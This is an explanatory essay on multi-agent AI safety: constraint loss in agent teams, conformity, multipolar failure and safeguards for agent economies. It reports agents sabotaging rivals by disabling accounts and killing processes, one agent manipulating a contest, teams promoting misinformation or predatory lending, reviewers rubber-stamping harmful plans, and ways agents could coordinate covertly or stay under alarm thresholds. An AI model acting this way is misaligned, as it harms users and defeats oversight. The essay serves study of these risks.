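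The graders might have rewarded cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals, without knowing who had written them, on what would happen if the client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, the same gap the graders had found. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal.

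The bank's request produced one of the widest gaps. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances. The team planned to look for customers in low-income areas, offer them refinancing every 18 months and prepare documents to defend the scheme to regulators.

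### How a team loses a constraint

A manager that splits up a job has to describe each part to the agent that will do it. A constraint on the whole job disappears unless the manager copies it into those descriptions. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that searched the web or projected revenue just did their part. A single agent saw the whole request and almost always discussed the ethics.

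*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) introduces the term "constraint drift" for the process by which a safety constraint loses its practical force while a team of agents works. The paper recommends storing safety constraints in a signed record, passing them on with every delegated task, and checking them before any critical action.

Knowledge can get lost in the same way. In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), each agent in a simulated company knew only its own department's rules about data, so an engineer had not seen the personnel or finance rules. Violations were concentrated where data passed between departments. With the same division of knowledge, Claude Opus 4.6 committed a violation in 13.8% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 97.5%.

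Shen and colleagues also found that agents could object without changing the result. Consultants who raised ethical concerns got no reply, and the others then stopped emailing them. Those still discussing the proposal could then all agree, although nobody had changed their mind. Agents who stayed in the discussion often added a caveat to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it.

Reviewers in the software team were just as ineffective. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a ranking that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced ranking but approved the request without mentioning the conflict.

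Teams can also lose facts that have nothing to do with ethics. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also knew something that favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running on the other models did so in 17–36%.

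### The recommender that promoted false news

One pair of runs on the news task shows how far a team can stray from its instructions. The brief asked for 50 articles with more than 5 million views in total, of which fewer than 5% could be misinformation. The single agent ranked the articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

so a false article had to be much more engaging than a true one to rank above it. The team's code used

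0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest totals first. With a confidence of 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets 0.87, and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.31. The team was therefore promoting the articles it considered false.

The team's list was 88% misinformation, against a limit of 5%, and had 4.1 million views. The single agent's list also broke the limit, but by much less, with 20% misinformation and 2.7 million views. A different agent in the team had written the documentation, which gave the goal as minimising misinformation but put the limit at 20% instead of 5%.

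The team does not appear to have sacrificed truth for views, because its formula did not include views. It got more of them because the researchers had made false articles more popular. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) later used a version of the task in which a list chosen purely for views would be 72% misinformation and have 4.3 million views. If the earlier test articles were similar, the team recommended more misinformation than a system selecting only for views would have. The most likely explanation is that one agent reversed the ranking and no other agent detected the error.

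This was a single run, but the teams also differed from single agents across all 50 runs of the task. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, in 30 runs, while the teams relied on a language model alone in 37.

### Where the gap shrinks or disappears

The result depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far the teams fell below single agents on ethics, with scores scaled to between 0 and 1.

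| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The gap between single agents and teams almost vanished in two of the settings. On the news task, Opus 4.5 made both more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, so its teams had little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their results are weak evidence about teamwork. The models were also graded against Claude's constitution, which is an odd standard for OpenAI models. When the researchers used OpenAI's own published specification instead, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios.

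Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none. Neither size nor structure had much effect on the scores. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics did affect them, and even a few such agents lowered a team's ethics score without a matching gain in business.

The researchers also chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so their results do not show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work. In an earlier workshop abstract, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, they reported the effect "across all settings", but they have since changed "are" in the title to "can be".

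Single agents can also lose constraints. A program that runs an agent for a long time has to summarise the agent's history to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that the summary may leave out a safety rule that has not come up recently. The software tasks in this comparison needed only four to six main files, which one agent could easily keep track of. A single agent might have less of an advantage on a job that lasts for weeks.

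### Nobody's job to check

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether newer models would close the gap. Their team had one manager and eight coders, who could not message one another. In the sepsis task, the system was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

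(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient, so the agents had to give up at least one of the goals. The next table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than single agents did, with the most capable model, Mythos Preview, at the bottom.

| Model | Sepsis treatment | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
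| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so greater capability did not reliably help. The size of the gap also depends on details of the set-up. For Opus 4.1, the earlier study found a gap of about 15 points on the sepsis task, three times the gap here.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher among runs that matched on those three behaviours. The researchers did not assign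 the behaviours at random, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap.

Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat closed most of the gap on the sepsis task for Mythos Preview but none of it for Opus 4.6. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any file. Teams that did both scored slightly higher on average than single agents on the sepsis task and closed about two-thirds of the gap on the news task.

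These results complicate Drexler's case for bounded services. The coders in these teams kept to their own jobs, much as his services would, and no coder's job included a constraint on the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues note that an agent that ignores the limits of its assignment can be dangerous too. They avoid both problems with a safety lead, an agent whose assignment includes the whole system. Their experiments used only Claude models, so nobody knows whether the remedy works for other models.

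### Breaking a rule is not fixation

Both studies measure how closely agents follow a specification or meet a safety goal, and neither tests for single-minded pursuit. On the bank's request, the single agent was arguably more extreme than the team, because it gave up almost all of the business goal while the team kept some ethics. Most people would prefer the single agent's answer because it respects the bank's customers, not because it balances the two goals more evenly. None of the teams kept trying to increase profits or views after finishing the task.

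*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a problem closer to fixation, "goal drift", in which a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall task. An agent may keep searching for information it already has. In a team, an agent assigned to verify answers may reject results that are good enough because it puts too much weight on certainty. Dividing the work makes goal drift easier, since each agent starts with a narrower goal than the team's.

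Anthropic created a sharper conflict by giving three copies of a model incompatible instructions. Each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. The agents soon began to sabotage one another by disabling accounts, writing scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes and disguising their code as another agent's work. This is fairly single-minded behaviour within the task, although the task ends once the program is converted.

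The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their original instructions. This resembles the bargains that Wentworth and Lorell expect among agents with different goals. However, the agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win, and this kind of manoeuvring can distort such bargains.

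### Following the majority

Agents in larger populations can influence one another even when they have no manager or shared task. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from gun control to cats versus dogs. In a typical simulation, 50 copies of a model each held one of two opinions. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw what all the others supported and stated its own choice. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons.

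The researchers described the state of the group by *m*, the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

*P* = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, *h* measures the model's own leaning towards the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

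Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion about 69% of the time. If 95% of the others hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only about 6% of the time. The group can then stay stuck, with about 94% of its members supporting the opinion each of them leans against. If *h* is 0.3, the agents' own leaning is strong enough to return the majority to the first opinion.

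In general, a group can get stuck on the opinion it leans against if *β* is greater than 1 and the size of *h* is below

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This limit is about 0.27 when *β* is 2 and 0.54 when *β* is 4, so agents that conform more can get stuck against a stronger leaning of their own.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a ChatGPT model. When groups of Gemma agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly all the groups stayed with it. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups always settled on renewables, whatever the starting split. Groups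 of Llama 3.1 8B agents did not get stuck on the gender question either.

Temporary influence can change a group's opinion lastingly. The researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. On the gender question, the group kept its new opinion afterwards. On a similar question about renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it ends up on the opposite side from the one it would reach from an even start. That may have nothing to do with human values, and some of the pairs were harmless, such as pizza against pasta. Conformity can also help as well as harm, since a group whose majority starts with a good position will resist a few agents that argue for a worse one.

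### What changes as the group grows

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents playing a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and never sees the whole group.

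The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words. Calling a language model at every step would have been too slow for large groups, so they recorded how likely each model was to pick each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory. They then used these probabilities in simulations. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to an article by Quadir for City St George's, University of London.

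A group could exaggerate or reverse its members' preference, or develop one that no member had started with. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them came to favour "African".

| Number of agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | about 100% |

If the same agents had voted independently, each word would have won half the time, no matter how many agents took part. The preference came from how the agents reacted to their recent encounters.

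Groups of every model became more predictable as they grew, but at very different sizes. Two Llama agents were enough to make the result certain for one pair of words, while QwQ needed about 10,000 for another pair. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal. The general pattern also had exceptions, since large groups of Llama agents never fully agreed on "old" or "young".

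Earlier work by De Marzo and others, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), seems to suggest the opposite. It found that agents follow the majority less as their group grows, until the group can no longer agree. But those agents read a list of everyone's opinions, whereas Flint and colleagues' agents dealt with one partner at a time. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the earlier limit to perception, since agreement fails only if agents respond less to the same majority as the list gets longer. The information each agent sees may therefore matter more than the number of agents.

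The game rewarded agreement on a word, which is different from pursuing an objective. Flint and colleagues also say they did not measure misalignment with human values. Their results still count against the idea that a large population will keep varied preferences just because it has many members.

### When more agents dilute an objective

Adding an agent weakens a team's focus on its main objective only if that agent gives weight to something else and can affect the result. Suppose each of eight agents has a 90% chance of respecting a safety limit, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop a plan that breaks the limit, such a plan gets through only when all eight fail, a chance of one in 100 million. If instead each agent builds one part of the system and one unsafe part is enough to break the limit, the team respects it only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), compared with 90%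 for one agent doing the whole job.

Shen and colleagues' teams were closer to the second arrangement, because objectors could not stop the work. In the later study, the safety lead moved teams closer to the first. Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, so a veto would help less than the figure of one in 100 million implies.

A team of agents can become more single-minded when agents that object drop out of the discussion, when each agent receives part of the goal but none of the limits, or when agents copy the majority. Discussion may also make agents more willing to sacrifice other things for the goal. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), every model tested judged it more acceptable to harm one person to benefit others when deliberating in a group than when deciding alone.

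The missing experiment would compare a single agent with teams on a task where fixation is possible, such as Pihlakas and Kuriakose's task with two goods. The single agent and the teams would need the same model, the same total computing budget and several hundred steps. In some teams, every agent would see the totals for both goods. In others, each agent would look after one good, with or without the power to veto a plan that neglected it. If all the teams neglected a good less often than the single agent, dividing the work would itself seem to protect against fixation. If only the teams with vetoes did better, the protection would come from the authority to stop a plan. Following Flint and colleagues, researchers should also repeat the test with teams of several sizes, since a result for eight agents may not hold for eighty.

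## What architecture changes about overall risk

An architecture that makes single-minded goal pursuit less likely does not necessarily make AI safer. Ten AI systems have more chances to go wrong than one, although if one does, the other nine might stop it. Some of the disasters that researchers describe also don't involve a single-minded system.

### One AI or many

Beren Millidge compares two futures in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). In AI monotheism, a single AI ends up controlling everything. In AI polytheism, many AIs of roughly similar power compete and cooperate for a long time. He describes the whole discussion as highly speculative.

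The main advantage of having many systems is that people can learn from mistakes. An AI that takes control of the world needs the right goals from the start, because nobody can correct it afterwards. If no AI is in control, people can study what went wrong with one and do better with the next. Millidge points out that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or any model like it. A few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked fairly well.

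Other AI systems may also be able to contain a dangerous one, much as societies survive having some criminals. Millidge expects this to work if defence is at least as easy as attack and enough of the other AIs have good goals. If attack is much easier, a single rogue AI could do immense damage before the others stopped it.

A leading AI might escape this balance by improving itself faster than its rivals can catch up. Suppose capability doubles every *T* months and the leader is *L* months ahead of a rival that improves at the same rate. The leader is then

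2^(*L*/*T*)

times as capable. With a lead of six months and a doubling time of four months, that is about 2.8 times. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would make the leader about 67 million times as capable. Millidge leans weakly against such rapid doubling, partly because training a new model takes months. He also expects weaker AIs to form coalitions against the leader, as people do in strategy games when one player is about to win.

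Millidge concedes that a world of many AIs could be the more dangerous one. An AI that spends everything on expansion will grow faster than one that spends some of its resources on helping people. AIs that keep learning from one another may change their values, and almost any random change would take them further from human ones. A coalition can stop one AI from taking over, but its members may care no more about people than the AI they stopped. Many safety measures that keep a misaligned AI from seizing power also keep a well-aligned one from removing dangerous rivals.

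### When ten agents are safer than one

Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of becoming fixated. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fixates is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

and the chance that all ten do is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the agents are copies that always fail together, both chances are 5%, the same as for a single agent.

Real agents probably fall between these extremes. The middle column of the table assumes a 2% chance of a shared flaw that makes all ten agents fixate. If there is no shared flaw, each agent has about a 3.1% chance of fixating on its own, so its total risk is still 5%.

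| Agents that must fixate to cause a disaster | Independent agents | Partly shared flaws | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 40% | 28% | 5% |
| At least two | 8.6% | 5.5% | 5% |
| At least three | 1.2% | 2.3% | 5% |
| All ten | about 0% | 2% | 5% |

Ten independent agents are more dangerous than one if one or two fixated agents are enough to cause a disaster, and safer if it takes three or more. The number needed depends largely on Millidge's balance between attack and defence. A small shared flaw matters most when a disaster requires many agents to fail, because it raises the chance of all ten failing from almost zero to one in fifty.

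This comparison treats one fixated agent among ten as no less capable than a fixated agent working alone. In practice it might control only a tenth of the resources, which would lower the group's risk. But agents that start out independent may not stay independent, since agents in the opinion experiments tended to copy the majority.

### Disasters that need no fixated agent

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes ways that AI could destroy humanity without any single system or person being the cause. In its main story, the Production Web, companies adopt software that automates their management. Those that hold back fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. The automated companies trade with one another too quickly for governments to follow, and they sell people such cheap goods that nobody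 can make a legal case against them. Eventually they can operate without people, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding faster production. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

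Critch describes each company as loosely maximising production, but competition would push the economy towards maximising production even if some companies had other goals. A company that gave up output to protect drinking water would lose ground to its rivals. The economy could therefore sacrifice everything else to production even if most companies began with broader aims. Critch advises against thinking of such a process as an agent, because that would add confusion.

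In another of his stories, the Flash War, two countries build AI systems that detect attacks and automatically retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone, though neither system has a drive for more of anything. The same could happen if people made the final decision but had orders to act on the system's warnings. Better detection would reduce the danger, but much of that danger comes from the countries' policy of deterring threats with threats.

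*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests that developers could avoid costly conflicts between AIs by building either separate, compatible systems or a single joint system. The joint system seems better for the world, but developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. Having fewer independent agents could therefore reduce the risk of war while making people more dependent on one system.

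### Whether aligned systems would solve the problem

Paul Christiano replied to Critch that the Production Web depends on AIs failing to serve their owners. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would warn them where the economy was heading. If food or oxygen became scarce, the AI would work as hard to secure them for people as other machines worked to supply factories. Aligned AIs could also help people negotiate agreements that prevent the disaster.

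Critch answered that company boards might choose to give up control. At first, an AI chief executive would regularly check its plans with the board. These meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to hold fewer, while wishing that other boards would stop doing the same. Suppose two companies each earn 8 if both keep the meetings and 5 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each company earns more by dropping the meetings, whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 5 instead of 8. An AI pursuing only its own company's earnings would also recommend dropping them, unless it could arrange a binding deal between the two companies.

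Christiano considered an AI misaligned if it kept its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wanted. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much an aligned AI would do on its own initiative. Another participant in the discussion thought aligned AIs would warn governments as well as companies, and that a few powerful countries could then force a slowdown.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests. A typical company reinvests 99%, and a more humane one reinvests 95% and spends the difference on people. By the time the typical company has grown 10,000-fold, the humane one has grown about 6,900-fold, so it is still a serious competitor. If looking after people cut its reinvestment to 50%, it would have grown only about 105-fold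 in that time. Christiano gave a similar example and thought the real cost was very low. Critch thought that even small advantages for ruthless companies could add up, especially if other companies copied them to keep pace.

Christiano's reply is more convincing for the Production Web, which leaves people and their AIs years to notice the problem and negotiate. A flash war could be over before anyone had time to intervene. One commenter argued that even in that case, an AI capable enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to predict the danger.

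Coordination may still be difficult even with good advice. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano granted that people might struggle to take work back from AIs that weren't doing what they wanted. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, it isn't clear who else would do the work, and opting out together could be a very hard coordination problem. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common belief that people cannot coordinate to limit AI risk. She notes that some people who seem to be giving in to the arms race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent danger.

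A reviewer of Critch's post found another weakness in his stories, which assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. This could slow the process enough for governments to act. Critch favoured both making individual AIs care about human survival and reducing the pressure to compete.

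### General intelligence from a network

A group of agents might also become dangerous because of what they can do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform.

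In one example, an agent coordinates a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends, then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. Agents that can find and hire one another could combine their skills in this way across many fields.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks partly because using a single model for every task would be too expensive when cheaper specialists are good enough. They also noted that most individual models could not then complete software tasks that took a person three hours. The cost argument still applies, but the second reason has weakened because today's best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

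Tomašev and colleagues build on Drexler's model of specialised services but worry that people might not notice when a collection of agents became generally intelligent. Developers can test a single model before release, but there may be no clear point at which a network becomes generally intelligent. The researchers suggest watching for tasks that the network can do but no single agent can, and for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

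### Safeguards for a network of agents

The main proposal in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is to have agents trade inside a controlled market called a sandbox economy. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish impermeable sandboxes, which are sealed off from the human economy, from permeable ones, which are connected to it. They treat an unplanned economy with open boundaries as the default outcome. They favour a permeable sandbox in which people define and monitor every connection, combined with three further layers of protection.

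| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Control how agents deal with one another | Monitored connections to the outside world, taxes on harmful activity, automatic halts, deposits that agents lose for misconduct |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out of the market | Resistance to attacks, a reliable way to interrupt each agent, individual sandboxes |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find and stop unexpected problems | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, repeated attempts to break the system |
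| Regulation | Enforce accountability from outside | Liability rules, safety standards, insurance, limits on the concentration of power, international agreements |

Some of these measures could restrain an agent even if its goal has no limit. Suppose an agent gains 1 from every unit of computing power, however many it has. If the market sets the price of the next unit at 0.05 times the number the agent already holds, the agent stops buying at about 20 units, because the next unit would cost as much as the agent would gain from it. A tax that rises with an agent's holdings can create the diminishing returns that the agent's goal lacks. This works only if the agent cannot evade the tax, for example by setting up other agents to buy on its behalf. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose linking every agent, including any that other agents create, to a verified legal owner.

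The layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only one event in 10,000 gets past them all. But if all four share a weakness that lets 1% of events through, at least one in 100 gets past them. Using the same model for the agents and the automated judges that check their work could easily create such a weakness.

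The sandbox also has to let agents do useful work. Every connection to the outside world makes the market more valuable and gives a dangerous agent another possible way out. Human approval of important actions would help, but the agents might produce too many requests for people to check, or learn to manipulate the reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their safeguards still need development, and they do not test the combined system.

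### Danger without a narrow goal

Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory, argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint. He expected it to become harder to satisfy as systems became more intelligent and therefore more complex. Critics replied that a system can be dangerous without meeting this constraint. They thought the system's influence over the world and people's ability to choose how it used that influence mattered more.

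The critics' main example is humans, who have many conflicting goals and often undermine their own plans. People still build roads and helicopters, and the fate of gorillas depends on them. One critic imagined giving the US Congress the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. Congress was one of the least coherent organisations in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, but the critic still expected it to pursue useful intermediate goals, such as gaining resources.

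Inconsistency offers some protection against long plans. A system with a 90% chance of sticking to its aim at each step would complete a 20-step plan without changing its aim only about 12% of the time, but a two-step plan 81% of the time. Such a system could be bad at taking over the world gradually and still be dangerous if it controlled weapons or a power grid.

Having several goals protects people only if their welfare is one of them. Suppose a system divides a million units of resources between its own projects, *x*, and human welfare, *h*, and cares 999 times as much about its projects:

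*U* = 0.999 ln *x* + 0.001 ln *h*.

With this function, each share of the resources equals its weight, so people get 1,000 units. With the same weights but no logarithms, people would get nothing. Diminishing returns could therefore make an enormous difference to people if an AI cared about them only slightly.

This is the strongest reason to want AI systems to be less fixated on a single goal, even though other dangers would remain. But dividing a system into parts is not enough to make it safe, because ten agents may have ten different goals, none of which includes human welfare, whether or not they bargain to act as one agent.

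### Oversight and responsibility

With a single AI system, people know what to test and what to switch off, and usually which company to hold responsible. But it is hard to find out what goals the system has learned, because it reasons inside a neural network that people only partly understand. With many agents, people can also watch the messages and payments that pass between them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that this may make a network of agents easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can slow down transactions or isolate one agent while the others keep working.

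The advantage disappears if agents find ways to coordinate without being detected. They do not have to exchange messages to do this. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high by watching how the market responds. Agents could also learn how much activity sets off an alarm and stay just below that level. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping some alarm thresholds secret and changing them over time.

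Switching off a network of agents is harder than switching off one system, because an agent may already have passed parts of its job to others, which will carry on without it. To stop the whole job, overseers would need a record of every delegated task. They would also need a safe way to restart the job after a false alarm.

Agreement among agents can also mislead overseers. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that similar agents may all make the same mistake with high confidence, which looks just like several successful checks. Suppose half of all plans are unsafe, and a reviewer approves every safe plan and 10% of unsafe ones. A plan that one reviewer approves has about a 9% chance of being unsafe. If three independent reviewers approve it, the chance falls to 0.1%, but if the three always make the same mistakes, it stays at 9%. Overseers therefore need to know how similar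 the reviewers are as well as how many approved the plan.

When something goes wrong, it may be hard to say who is responsible, because each agent may have contributed only a little and different companies may own the agents. Tomašev and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. They propose tamper-resistant records that would let investigators trace a harmful outcome to the decisions that caused it. They also suggest that the law could treat a group of agents like a company, which can be liable as a single entity. This would suit a team with one owner better than a market in which thousands of owners' agents interact briefly.

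Liability may not help much if every company responds reasonably to the same bad incentives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's idea of agent-agnostic processes, says such cases call for examining the whole market's structure, including monopolies, regulation and unions, instead of individual firms' choices. Governments might then have to change the rules for everyone, even if no company has broken the existing ones.

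Enforcing rules across a network requires some central authority, for example to register agents and halt trading in an emergency. This removes part of the advantage of having many systems, because the safety of them all then depends on one institution. If powerful people or the agents themselves gained control of that institution, they could disable the safeguards or use them against everyone else.
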